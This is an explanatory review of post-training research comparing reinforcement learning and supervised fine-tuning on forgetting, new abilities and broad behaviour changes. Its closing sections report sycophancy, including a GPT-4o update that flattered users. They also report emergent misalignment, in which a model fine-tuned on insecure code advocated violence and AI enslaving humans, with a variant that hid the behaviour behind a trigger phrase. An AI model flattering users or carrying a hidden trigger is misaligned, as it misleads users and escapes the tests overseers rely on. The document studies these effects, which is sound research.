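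Training settings affect how much a model forgets, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With RL, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as the score on the new task rose, whereas with SFT they fell substantially, especially in mathematics. For SFT on chemistry, the trade-off was similar in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

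The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which old abilities are at risk. Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

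### Two solutions at different distances

In the digit task, any even digit is a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so many different policies can solve it. A policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers. Suppose the picture shows a 4, and the network starts with the probabilities in the first row:

| Policy | "4" | "8" | "9" (wrong) | Correct | KL divergence from start |
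|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| A | 72% | 24% | 4% | 96% | 0.18 |
| B | 4% | 92% | 4% | 96% | 1.64 |

The last column measures how far each policy is from the starting probabilities. It is the sum, over the three answers, of the starting probability times ln(starting probability / new probability). For policy A, this is 0.6 ln(60/72) + 0.2 ln(20/24) + 0.2 ln(20/4), or 0.18. Policies A and B are equally accurate, but B is about nine times as far from the starting probabilities.

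On-policy training tends towards A. If the network samples answers and learns only from the correct ones, it trains on "4" three times as often as "8", so that ratio can stay the same while the wrong answer becomes rarer. SFT moves the network towards whatever labels the developer supplies. If every even digit is labelled "8", the network ends up near B.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that discarding a model's wrong answers gives the always-correct policy closest to the original model. They also proved that, under conditions neural networks do not generally meet, policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, converge to the closest correct policy the model can represent.

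Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers calculated the closest correct policy for the digit task and used it to label the SFT data, and SFT then forgot less than RL. The second showed that RL's on-policy sampling mattered more than its push away from wrong answers. On chemistry, an RL method that learned only from correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which learned from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers written by other models, forgot about as much as SFT.

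### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Forward KL averages over answers from the target distribution and is large when the model gives a low probability to answers that are common in the target. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers and is large when the model often gives answers that are rare in the target. Lambert shows that SFT minimises forward KL, with the training data as the target. RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, and its target is the starting model's distribution, reweighted towards answers with high rewards.

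A model can have a low reverse KL while covering only one peak of a target that has two, whereas forward KL is high if the model misses either peak. This seems to suggest that RL should forget more. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Retaining by Doing* with a simulation in which answers are points on a line. The target had a large peak at −3 for old knowledge and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task.

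When the model had only one peak, it had to move that peak away from the old knowledge to learn the new task. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 (out of 1), its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two peaks, one near the old knowledge and a spare one at 0.5, reverse KL caused less forgetting. It moved the spare peak to the new data and left the old one almost unchanged. Forward KL stretched the spare peak towards the new data but also drew probability away from the old peak, reducing the overlap there by 0.12. Reverse KL also caused forgetting if the new peak was much further away.

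Chen and colleagues argue that a language model, with its many abilities, is more like the model with two peaks. But the direction of the KL divergence may not fully explain the difference. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves in a similar setting that if SFT trains only on new data, its best solution gives the old peak no weight, while the target for RL includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as the objectives.

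### On-policy data and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the term in the RL formula that keeps the old behaviour in the target, so one might expect it to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. In SFT, the model learned to imitate correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The loss is an average over tasks that were not part of the training.

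| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following constraints (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic (Countdown) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, produced smaller gains than GRPO but still caused much less forgetting than SFT. This left on-policy data as the most likely explanation.

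The data only had to be approximately up to date. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, because those answers became outdated as training changed the model. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, SFT on those answers matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than sampling new answers at every step, as RL does.

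The same study casts doubt on the idea that KL divergence predicts forgetting in general. Across its models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points after SFT on its own MMLU answers, with a KL divergence of 39, but lost nothing after RL on Countdown, even though the KL divergence was 71.

Other work raises similar doubts. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that an RL-trained model forgot less than an SFT model even though its KL divergence, measured on the old tasks, was larger. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how much performance on an old task can fall, but the limit depends on the KL divergence on that task's own prompts. A small change on chemistry questions does not guarantee a small change on programming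 questions.

### SFT with gentler settings

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenged the role of on-policy data more directly. They argued that earlier comparisons had used SFT settings that caused unnecessary forgetting. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1 point but preserved 9 points on the old ones. They also repeated Chen and colleagues' MMLU experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, where SFT had lost 38.5 points. With better settings, SFT matched RL's gain with essentially no forgetting.

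On-policy data is therefore not necessary for keeping old abilities, but it may make the right settings easier to find. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that can see the correct answer guides the model's own attempts. They did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On questions from the US bar exam, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates.

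Most of the losses were on tests where the model had to write an answer, while scores on multiple-choice tests were fairly stable. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a failure to use knowledge the model still has.

The source of the answers used for SFT also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied SFT to two models using answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B forgot much more than Qwen3-14B, which belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B. After SFT, Qwen3-14B even beat the RL-trained models on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

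### Comparing features inside the models

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models for the difference between SFT and RL. They trained two base models on 47,000 mathematics problems. SFT trained them to imitate Qwen3-32B's full reasoning, while RL rewarded only correct final answers. The last column averages five tests outside mathematics, including the two shown.

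| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science) | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 55.6 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, RL added only 2 points outside mathematics, and most of its lead over SFT came from SFT losing points. The smaller model gained 10 points, largely on CommonsenseQA. The base model scored no better than guessing on that test, which has five options per question, so answer format may again explain part of the gain.

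To compare the models internally, the researchers used a sparse crosscoder. This is a separate small network that receives the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) from two or more models. It learns to rebuild them from a shared list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to a step in an algebraic argument, for example. The crosscoder also learns how strongly each feature contributes to each model's activations, which gives a score:

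score = strength in trained model / (strength in base model + strength in trained model)

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. A score near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the trained model, and a score near 0 means training has nearly eliminated it.

Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced many with scores above 0.8 and removed others, while RL produced few at either extreme. The researchers also listed the 50 most distinctive features at five points in training. Many features stayed on the SFT list from an early stage, while the RL list changed almost completely from one point to the next until near the end. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same patterns.

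These differences may not come from RL itself. SFT trained the model to reproduce another model's reasoning word for word, and it used a learning rate 50 times higher. Joshi and colleagues showed how much that setting can matter. Crosscoders can also miss small changes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that crosscoder training favours shared features, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) says that standard crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover subtle fine-tuning effects.

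### Switching features off and on

Shi and colleagues then looked for features that caused the improvement outside mathematics. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right, and selected the features that were much more active in the RL-trained model on all five tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Switching these features off made the RL-trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions, depending on the model and test. Setting them to a high value in the base models corrected 13% to 56%. The effects also appeared on two tests that were not used to choose the features. The researchers concluded that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not normally use it.

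The selection of questions weakens this conclusion. The RL-trained model had answered all of them correctly and the base model none, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. PIQA, one of the two additional tests, offers two options per question, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. Amplifying the features corrected 28% and 33% of the PIQA questions, but an intervention that changed answers at random could do the same. The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would help show whether the effect depends on the features selected. It also covers only training on mathematics and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

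### Whether the explanation applies to RLHF

RLHF with PPO or GRPO is also on-policy, so it too should favour nearby solutions. The proof about the closest correct policy does not apply directly, because it assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. A reward model gives graded scores, so training can keep pushing towards a rare answer that scores slightly higher, even when common answers are already good.

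Evidence from RLHF shows that on-policy data is not enough to prevent forgetting. InstructGPT's alignment tax is one example. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B lost 12% to 16% of the base model's capabilities after RLHF with a standard on-policy algorithm, but only 4% to 5% with a version that penalised large updates more smoothly.

The main experiments on forgetting all used rewards that a program could check. SimPO is the closest they come to preference training, and its results suggest that methods trained on fixed pairs of answers, such as DPO, may lack RL's advantage. A direct test would train the same starting model with RLHF and with carefully tuned SFT, then compare what each version had forgotten at the same level of human approval. In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues still listed preference optimisation among the methods that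 researchers had yet to examine in this way.

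## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

If reinforcement learning (RL) favours correct solutions close to those the starting model already produces, the trained model may forget little but also discover little. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gains almost all of its abilities in pretraining, and since 2025 researchers have tested a similar idea on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics and programming. Average scores cannot show whether RL adds abilities, because they rise both when a model solves new problems and when it more often solves problems it could already solve.

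### Counting success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. If RL raises the success rate per attempt to 80%, pass@1 rises by 78 points and pass@256 hardly changes, as expected when RL elicits an ability the base model already had. If the base model had no chance of solving the problem and RL raised its success rate to the same 80%, pass@256 would rise from 0% to almost 100%.

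In practice, researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain a correct one:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three. Of these, 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

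### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR, allowing each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics comparison used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and versions of these that other researchers had trained with RL. The mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K's word problems to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. Other tests covered programming and questions about diagrams.

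Across the tests, the RL-trained model did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base model caught up and usually overtook it with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

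| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. Over the same period, pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points. Much of the later training therefore made the model more reliable on the problems it trained on while reducing the range of new problems it could solve.

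The RL-trained models also solved almost no problems that the base models had not. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 problems at least once and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding reasoning it could already produce but does not give it fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's answers, did raise the whole pass@k curve. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, but they checked only two problems.

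### Lucky guesses and short training

Yue and colleagues addressed the objection that a base model can reach the right number by bad reasoning if it has enough attempts. They read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME24, the figures were five of six for the base model and four of six for the RL-trained model.

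These checks reduce the problem but do not remove it. The study prints two base-model solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one of them, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The model's method is valid, but it reaches the right answer only because the two errors happen to cancel. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

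Less varied answers explain only part of the RL-trained model's lower pass@k. When the researchers made the model sample more randomly, until its answers were about as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Another objection is that 450 steps is a short run. Yue and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether models trained with RL at a much larger scale would eventually overtake their base models. ProRL trained models for much longer and reported that they learned to solve problems their starting models could not.

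Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested this claim on 20 released RL models, including ProRL v2. All of them had started from models that already wrote long reasoning before answering. Yang divided each model's gain at pass@1 into three parts:

- **Finishing:** giving an answer before reaching the limit on the number of tokens.
- **Reliability:** being right more often when the model does finish.
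- **Reach:** solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count with the two models swapped.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For ProRL v2 on physics, the whole gain at the token limit used in its training came from finishing more answers within that limit. A larger limit would have given the starting models much of the same benefit. On the problems where RL had helped most at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

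Eight attempts are too few to show that a model cannot solve a problem, because a model with a 2% chance per attempt would fail all eight 85% of the time. Yang therefore re-examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. After further sampling or reading, just 3.5% of them still counted as solved only by the RL model. This is good evidence that long training does not automatically produce new abilities, although the study includes few very long runs and no model above 32 billion parameters.

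### What a model learns from eight attempts

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of these models, helps explain the limit. It scores each rollout against the others for the same problem, commonly in groups of eight. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

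Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculated how often a group contains both right and wrong answers:

chance of a useful group = 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

If a model makes eight independent attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one is correct is over 99% when its success rate is 50%, 15% when the rate is 2%, and under 1% when it is 0.1%. A model can still get better at a problem it has never solved, because training on related problems changes the same weights.

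In RLHF, a group of eight bad answers can still produce an update, because the reward model can give each one a different score. The update helps only if the scores reflect progress towards a correct answer, but the reward model may instead give the highest score to the wrong answer that sounds most confident or is best written.

### How many rewards it takes

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how many times a learner must ask for a reward. For prompts where the base model gives the correct answer with probability at least α, the number needed to reduce the error to ε is roughly:

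number of reward queries ≈ (1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

Here γ measures how clearly the model's features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The term 1/α is 50 when α is 2% and a million when α is one in a million.

The number of queries becomes unmanageable when the base model does no better than choosing tokens at random. If an answer has 20 tokens and each could be any of ten, there are 10²⁰ possible answers. When only the complete answer earns a reward, the number of queries needed may grow exponentially with the answer's length. If the learner can check each token as it goes, it needs at most about ten tries at each of the 20 positions, or about 200 in total, before accounting for the formula's other factors.

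These are worst-case results for a simplified model with fixed features and one correct answer per prompt. Most mathematics problems have many valid solutions, and a language model's features change during training, so the results do not set a limit for a particular language model. They do show how much the difficulty depends on what the reward measures.

Clay and colleagues found a similar difference in practice on one AIME problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time. RL with a reward for the final answer raised the success rate to 10.2%. When another language model also gave credit for reaching any of five steps in a known solution, it rose to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues argue that the limit found by Yue and colleagues comes from infrequent rewards rather than from RL itself.

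The experiment trained and tested the model on the same problem, so it does not measure generalisation. The researchers also had to know the solution to design the reward, which is impossible for an unsolved problem. When they first used SFT to push the model's success rate to zero and then trained it with step rewards, the model learned to complete some of the steps but never reached the final answer.

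### Adding a few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues tried to make unsolved problems useful for RL. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to see which problems the model could solve. They then trained it with SFT on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model, for problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, and then with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

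They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a problem 256 times, 226 became solvable. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

This is evidence that post-training can extend what a model solves in a realistic number of attempts. However, RL was not the only cause, because the teacher's solutions added information from outside the model. The main comparison doesn't test those solutions without RL, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

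Some of the 226 successes may also be due to chance. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has about an even chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the starting models would probably have solved some of the 538 in a second set of attempts. The number of unsolved cases fell by only 188, to 350, so the trained models failed 38 problems that their starting models had solved.

The same experiment is also evidence against a general rule that ordinary RLVR narrows a model's range. The table shows pass@256 for two of the five models:

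| Model and test | Starting model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised Qwen3-8B's scores on both AIME tests and MATH500, and lowered Llama's on all three. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so those scores are noisy, but the two models also moved in opposite directions on MATH500, which has 500.

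*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for such conflicting results. RLVR mostly improves performance on easy problems, because the model keeps relying on the base model's features. Learning from hard problems can extend the range of problems the model solves, but also makes it forget some easy ones. Pass@k may then rise in areas outside the training data, where the model forgets little, and fall in the area it was trained on, where forgetting outweighs the gains.

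Brief post-training probably cannot supply the most basic skills. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that when pretraining left a model weak at retrieving and combining information, fine-tuning fixed this only if it lasted about as long as pretraining. In the paper's 8-billion-parameter models, even the simplest two-step reasoning began to appear only after a trillion tokens of pretraining.

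### New combinations of known parts

A model might learn something new by combining skills it already has. Fu and Liu (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, using four datasets that keep certain combinations out of training. In SCAN, for example, a model translates commands into actions. It may train on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", then be tested on "jump twice and turn left".

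Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and then GRPO gave better results than SFT alone on every test. The gain was largest for Llama on SCAN commands that need longer outputs than any in training. Accuracy on these commands rose from 11.9% to 18.5% with a reward for exact answers, and to 23.4% with a reward that also gave partial credit for the right actions and structure.

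They then gave the Llama models more attempts at the same test:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.0 | 20.7 | 23.8 |
| GRPO, exact answers | 18.6 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| GRPO, partial credit | 23.9 | 24.2 | 24.4 |

With ten attempts, the SFT model solved almost as many commands as the RL models. RL had therefore mostly turned the right combination from an occasional answer after SFT into the usual one. When the SFT models made mistakes, they also tended to copy common sequences from the training data more than the RL models did.

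This is still generalisation, because the commands were new and RL improved the first answer. But it is little evidence that RL taught the models to combine parts they could not combine before. About three-quarters of the longer commands remained unsolved after ten attempts under every method.

### Watching the probabilities change in chess

Language models have too many possible answers for researchers to track the probability of each one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by using chess, where a position has a limited number of legal moves and a chess engine can check the best one. The team, which included Pavel Izmailov of New York University, built models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and controlled every stage of training:

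1. Pretraining taught the models to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess.
2. SFT trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move in a chess puzzle.
3. RL with GRPO gave a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers then compared the probability of each move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but in other positions it strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured.

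These opposite effects help to explain why RL raised pass@1 consistently while pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models. In the model with 20 million parameters, however, pass@16 rose sharply at the start of RL. The changes also varied greatly from one position to another, which shows that RL does more than strengthen all of a model's existing preferences by the same amount.

However, a move with a probability below 5% can still appear over repeated attempts. At 4%, it would appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. The experiment shows that RL can find unlikely moves, which is a larger change than making a likely move more likely, but it does not show that RL can produce moves the base model could not.

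Pretraining also affected how much the models gained from RL. Models that predicted human games better reached higher scores after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more games improved faster. A smaller experiment with a language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. When computing power was scarce, more RL could not fully make up for weak pretraining. But the best share of computing power to use for RL grew as the total increased, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

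### Language drift on unfamiliar tasks

How a model writes may be another clue to whether it has learned something new. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied language drift, in which a model's written reasoning becomes strange or hard for others to follow. RLVR rewards only the final answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable. SFT trains the model to imitate written reasoning, which limits how far its language can drift. Sullivan and Koller proved both points for idealised versions of the two methods.

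They then trained three small base models on GSM8K with each method. To measure readability, they gave three other models part of the reasoning without the question and asked them to predict the answer the trained model would give. The last column compares readability after RLVR and SFT. A negative number means the RLVR model's reasoning was harder to follow.

| Base model | Correct before training | After SFT | After RLVR | Readability, RLVR minus SFT |
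|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 63% | 79% | 0.02 |

Language drift appeared in Llama and Gemma, which could barely do the task before training, but not in Qwen, which could already do most of it. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after answering, since the base model often kept inventing questions. The difference in readability remained between versions with similar accuracy. For Llama and Gemma, models from separate RLVR runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models from separate SFT runs, so the drift did not produce a shared new style.

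Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a side effect of discovering new behaviour. The pass@k argument weakens that interpretation. If its successes were spread evenly across problems, a model with an 8% success rate would solve a typical problem many times in 256 attempts, so Llama may already have had the ability but used it unreliably. The study also covers only one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two models in more than its initial score. The results are stronger evidence that drift accompanies large changes to a model than that those changes are new abilities.

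### Open mathematical problems

Most of these experiments used small models and problems with known answers, but in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Sullivan and Koller mention Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

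Nobody had written a solution for the model to memorise, so the result refutes the idea that pretraining limits finished systems to reproducing solutions that people have already found. It does not show how much RL contributed, because a finished system's performance also depends on pretraining, SFT, how long it can reason and how many attempts it gets. To isolate RL's contribution, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts.

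Even that comparison could be hard to interpret. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a billion attempts. If RL raised the success rate per step to 95%, the model would succeed about once in five attempts. The base model could already do each step, but without further training it would be unlikely to produce the whole proof in any practical number of attempts.

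## Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

The experiments on mathematics, programming and instructions tested whether a skill carried over to new tasks. A habit or a value can carry over too, as when InstructGPT learned to admit uncertainty and then hedged about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. Since 2022, researchers have found much larger effects of this kind. Some came from human feedback, but several of the most striking came from imitation or automatic grading.

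### Feedback that rewards flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested for it by putting a short biography of the user before a multiple-choice question and checking whether the answer matched the views such a person would probably hold. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view on more than 90% of questions about philosophy and about language-processing research. The models were about as sycophantic before RLHF as after it.

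Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five commercial and open assistants. When a user questioned its answer and asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To look for a cause, the researchers analysed about 15,000 of the human comparisons Anthropic had collected for RLHF. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

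Even a perfectly accurate reward model would favour some flattery, because people preferred it. This differs from reward over-optimisation, in which a model exploits the reward model's mistakes. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with RL, but they were already present when that stage began, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed too.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the combination of this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping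 sycophancy in check. The update had looked good in automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison that removed only the new reward, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It fits the finding of Sharma and colleagues well. It also shows why user approval is a poor check on this fault, since the people in the trial were making the same kind of judgement that had caused it.

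### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Users press the thumbs-up button in every kind of conversation, so it is not very surprising that the flattery appeared everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, studied much narrower training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the answer is code with a security flaw, such as one that lets an attacker read a database. The answers never mention the flaw, and nothing in the data concerns ethics, politics or people.

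They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers recommended violence, gave dangerous advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. Another model scored how far each answer departed from human values. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to eight selected questions after different kinds of fine-tuning.

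| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GPT-4o) | 0% |
| Insecure code, with no reason for the flaws | 20% |
| The same code, requested for a lesson on computer security | Almost none |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Under 1% |

The third row is the most informative because only the user's request differed, which now gave a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code. The answers were the same insecure programs, so the code alone cannot explain the misalignment. The purpose stated in the training prompts also affected how the model behaved in other conversations.

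The last row shows that this effect differs from a model simply losing its habit of refusing. A model trained to comply with harmful requests does what a malicious user asks, whereas the insecure-code model still refused most such requests but gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

The 20% figure overstates how often the model misbehaved in general, because the researchers had picked those eight questions for the responses they produced. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Other models also had lower rates on the eight questions, including about 5% for an open Qwen model specialised in code. In another version of the experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent, so a test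 without the phrase would have missed the problem.

### Characters in the base model

The leading explanation for why training on flawed code can lead a model to talk of enslaving humans starts with pretraining. A base model learns to continue text by every sort of writer, including careful teachers, fraudsters and fictional villains, so it must be able to imitate all of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. As *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) summarises their account, post-training picks out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. A change to the Assistant's traits then shows up wherever the Assistant appears.

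The reasoning resembles the Bayesian account of prompting, with characters in place of tasks. Suppose a model gives 99% of the weight to a well-meaning assistant and 1% to a malicious one, and the malicious assistant is 20 times as likely to provide flawed code without a warning. One such example raises the malicious character's share to 17%, and a second raises it to 80%. If the user has asked for flawed code for a lesson, both characters are about equally likely to provide it, so the share stays at about 1%. Fine-tuning does not literally make this calculation, and the model of Betley and colleagues still behaved well in most of its answers. But the account correctly predicts that the user's reason matters.

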